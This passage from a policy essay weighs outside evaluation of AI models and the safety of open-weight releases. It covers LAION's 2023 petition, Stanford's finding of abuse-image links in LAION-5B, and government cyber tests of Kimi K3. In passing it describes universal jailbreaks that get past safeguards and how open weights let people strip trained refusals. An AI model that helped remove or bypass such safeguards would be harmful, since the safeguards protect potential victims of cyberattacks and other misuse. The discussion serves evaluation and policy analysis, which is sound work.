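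Governments have started to make access less dependent on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, though Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and that a board committee "will aim to" review compliance by the same day. None of these milestones requires an auditor to publish anything, and each company will choose its own auditor.

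Two laws go further. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their providers, The Next Web reported. A company can't decline such an inspection as it could a request from Apollo. But if the inspectors report in confidence, other scientists still have to trust their findings.

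Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A test is less informative once developers have seen it, as the Alice riddle may illustrate, and every question a tester sends through an API reaches the provider's servers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that outside evaluation must protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions, and that existing arrangements protect the evaluator particularly poorly. They looked to cryptography and secure hardware for solutions. In principle, such a system could also compare a secret benchmark with a secret training set and reveal only how many questions appear in both. That would answer the question about Claude 3.5 Sonnet without publishing Anthropic's data. Anthropic would still have to agree to the comparison, or a regulator would have to require it, and somebody would need to verify that the files compared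 were the ones used in training.

### What each kind of access can settle

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model fail on problems it should be able to solve? | API access | GPT-4 and Alice's sisters |
| What could the model do without its safeguards? | A version without safeguards, or weights that the tester can modify | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
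| Could leaked questions produce this pattern of scores? | The weights of a comparable model | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the riddle |
| Did a tendency grow during training? | Checkpoints | o3 and the broken promise |
| Did these questions leak into this model? | The training data | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still unanswered |

Secrecy is not an obstacle in the first row, and in the second and fourth a developer can give chosen partners the access they need without publishing anything. Jitsev's claim is too strong if it means that nobody outside the company can evaluate a closed model or study its safety. It holds up much better for the last row, and for anyone who wants to repeat a privileged test without asking the developer first. A better riddle won't resolve Jitsev's complaint about secret training data, and the access given to the UK institute for GPT-6.2 Astra and to Apollo for o3 wasn't meant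 to resolve it.

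## Does releasing models and data openly make AI safer?

In March 2023, when some researchers and business leaders were calling for a pause in AI development, Jitsev and three LAION colleagues answered with their own petition. *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argued that AI would be safer if more people could study it. The four wanted much of that study done at the public supercomputing facility described earlier.

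### The petition and the letters

Their safety argument has four steps:

1. Researchers who can see a model's training data can work out what it has learned. Researchers with only API access cannot.
2. When a model is open, academics and hobbyists can look for risks too, so someone will find them sooner.
3. Early warning gives experts time to prepare countermeasures.
4. A pause would hold back public research while companies and governments carried on "in the dark".

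The petition called for restrictions on some of this work. The facility would include safety laboratories with security levels like those of biological research, where recognised experts would do high-risk work under rules set by democratic institutions. The laboratories would publish their findings, but the petition leaves open whether they would also publish a dangerous model. Biologists who work on lethal viruses publish papers but keep the viruses locked up, so the comparison, if taken seriously, is a reason to withhold the weights of some models.

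The argument against a pause depends on whether anyone could enforce one. If public laboratories stopped and secretive ones didn't, the danger described in the petition would come about. But a facility as large as the one proposed in the petition would be hard to hide from inspectors. Someone could also oppose a pause and still want companies to keep their model weights private.

The petition collected 3,627 signatures, about a third of the 10,000 goal reported in The Decoder's *LAION urges open AI models with continued rapid innovation*. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists the petition as failed and says the organiser never submitted it, but also gives a submission date of 1 June 2023.

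Jitsev signed two letters to the European Parliament later that year but is not named as an author of either. In the April letter, LAION argued that open data and models let researchers and authorities audit a system and develop defences. It also asked for rules proportionate to a model's risk and for secure "sandbox" testing of the most dangerous systems.

LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), the post presenting the September letter, makes the broader claim that open-source AI offers security "unmatched by closed systems", and cites the Linux operating system as the example to follow. It asks the EU to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology.

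### Is an open model like Linux?

A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can read the faulty code, correct it and send the correction to the people who maintain the system. Computers that install the update no longer have the fault.

Nobody can read through a model's billions of weights and spot the place where it will miscount Alice's sisters or help with a cyberattack, a difficulty that Jitsev and Cyron acknowledge. Researchers find such faults mostly by running tests, many of which also work through an API.

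Fixing a fault is harder still, because a developer can release a better version but nobody has to switch to it. Linux users install updates to protect themselves, but someone who uses a model to attack a hospital is not at risk from its faults and has good reason to keep the old copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, write that open weights come with "no undo button". They add that licences offer little protection, and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

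Closed models have many faults too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit Far.ai tested Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, and turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. The two companies can fix the models on their own servers, which updates them for every user.

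The comparison with Linux suits training data better, because people can inspect data directly. LAION's best-known dataset shows how well that works in practice.

### What Stanford found in LAION-5B

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset of the same name and lists Jitsev as the last of 16 authors. In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the dataset for child sexual abuse material, after someone outside Stanford had reported problematic content and could not get anyone to act.

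Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of images already known to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel explained the method to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team sent suspicious links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and never downloaded the images itself. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then used information in the dataset to choose further candidates to check.

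LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. That day, LAION (2023) pointed out that it had filtered the links before release. In August 2024 it issued Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion pairs. To clean the original, LAION (2024) compared it with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a further list from Thiel.

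| Count | Who reported it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Stanford | Suspected instances of abuse material |
| 1,008 | Stanford | Instances that outside experts confirmed |
| 2,861 | LAION | Matches on all the lists added together |
| 2,236 | LAION | Links removed, presumably after allowing for overlap between the lists |

Stanford's figures come from 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION says its 2,236 links include Stanford's 1,008 and calls the total a "strict upper bound" because many of the links are probably dead. That claim is too strong because LAION could match only images that the organisations had already catalogued, and it used exact fingerprints, which fail if an image is changed at all. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the Stanford team had found.

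About 30% of the links Thiel checked had already stopped working, but people may still have illegal images they downloaded while the links worked.

### Why both sides can cite the case

Thiel told Hendrix that the audit was possible only because LAION had published its data. Thiel suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees and wants their datasets opened to audit too.

However, the links had circulated for more than a year. LAION asked users to delete their copies but couldn't make them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central body hosts the images.

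Even removing the suspected links was risky. If LAION had removed nothing else, anyone could have listed them by comparing the two versions of the dataset. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other pairs. The less heavily filtered version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out 65 million pairs, of which about one in 29,000 contains a suspected link.

The case is weaker support for the idea that volunteers will find what is wrong. Thiel said people in the field had heard stories about bad material, but nobody had measured it, partly because the law forbids most people to look for it. A specialist team with access to restricted databases found it. 404 Media reports, citing messages on LAION's public chat server, that LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that such material might be present. Thiel believes a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION screen out every known image before release,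 and LAION now recommends that other dataset builders work with one.

LAION has a fair complaint. It says it learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before Stanford published them, and that earlier notice would have let it withdraw the links sooner.

The case is good evidence for outside audits but weaker evidence for unrestricted publication, because Thiel's team could have run the same search on a private copy before release. LAION has moved somewhat away from unrestricted publication, and now requires people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to conditions of use.

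### Small models can also do harm

Thiel thinks most of the harm comes from models trained on the data. The early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad section of LAION-5B that included explicit images and pictures of children, so they could combine the two. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people appeared to have used related models to make sexual images of schoolchildren.

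In Fortune (2023), Thiel called on websites to stop offering the older Stable Diffusion for download. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By then other developers had built on it, and Thiel estimated there were thousands of derived models. Although LAION could publish a cleaner dataset, nobody could correct the copies of Stable Diffusion already on other people's computers.

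This is a problem for anyone who treats small models as safe. Stable Diffusion runs on a home computer, and as Thiel says, the harm depends on what a model can do, not on how many parameters it has. Most of the models Jitsev's group has released are less worrying. CLIP can't generate images, and a language model that answers about half of the MMLU questions correctly is unlikely to help a hacker much.

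### Open weights near the frontier

The fear about the largest open-weight models is that criminals will use them to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards a developer has trained into a model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered in this way.

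Some developers provide few safeguards to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The Next Web, which reports these results, adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model.

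The argument became much louder in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined it before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code they like. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
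- In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so one success doesn't mean that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The comparison with the American models is also imperfect, because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards, whereas K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards in place. An attacker can therefore use nearly all of K3's ability, but only the part of a closed model's ability that its safeguards fail to block. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released K3's weights.

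*The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as calling open-weight models effectively "ungovernable" but also as saying that they "might be fine" with open weights at K3's level of risk. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that the leading closed companies wanted the government to eliminate their competition. Neither Ball nor Sacks is a neutral judge, since OpenAI stands to lose customers to free models and Sacks reportedly has hundreds of investments connected to AI.

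Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued that most plans for AI safety assume a few companies run the powerful models and can block dangerous uses or check who their customers are. Open weights remove that point of control. Some supporters of open software are worried too. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig, who founded Creative Commons, compared an open-weight model to a free bomb that people may not be able to defuse.

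The US government considered a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In October, China, where Moonshot is based, proposed export controls that would cover AI tools for generating malware.

### The replies

Supporters of open models answer that critics should count only the harm an open model makes possible beyond what closed alternatives already allow. Tech Brew (2024) describes a paper in *Science* by Stanford researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, that examines this "marginal risk." Withholding the weights achieves little if a criminal could already get the same help elsewhere.

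This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can fail over a series of releases. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this standard changes with every new model. Each developer can truthfully say that it has added little risk, even as the total risk keeps growing.

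Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's example shows that open models help organisations with good engineers, but it isn't much evidence about whether they help hospitals.

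### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A model trained to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out, so an attacker can benefit from removing its safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learned it. They concluded that this gives open-weight language models safeguards that resist tampering. These safeguards can't be tamper-proof, since a determined user could still supply the missing information, but that user would first have to find it.

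Moonshot tried something similar with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from two stages of training and kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

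| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the cuts | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to push the limits of cyber capability, and its filtered model scores below DeepSeek's. But filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs probably needs little extra training to exploit them, so filtering may work better for biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge. The scores also don't measure how easily someone could train the missing skills back in.

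This research is a good argument for Jitsev's standard, because outsiders can measure a filter's effect only by training the same model with and without it. They can start with small models that pose little danger. But full openness is risky here too, because code that finds dangerous text in order to delete it could also help someone collect that text, much as a list of LAION's deleted links would have helped people find the material behind them.

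### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only if they can show, with credible evidence, that they could keep its risks under control. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that, in high-risk fields, developers might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

Sharing a model only with approved scientists would let them repeat one another's work. It would also exclude many of the hobbyists and small laboratories that, according to the petition, could help find faults, and a single leak would undo the restriction.

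Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer may release an advanced model, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. The tests of K3 show that governments can measure some of the risk before the weights are released, but there was no agreed score at which Moonshot should have kept them private.

Jitsev's 2023 position is compatible with staged release, since the petition asked for secure laboratories and the April letter asked for rules based on risk. But Jitsev doesn't seem to have said publicly since then how they would handle misuse of open weights, or when they would withhold a model. Their only entry in LAION's *Notes* is about teaching language models to reason about chess, though they may have addressed these questions in a talk or an interview that attracted little notice.
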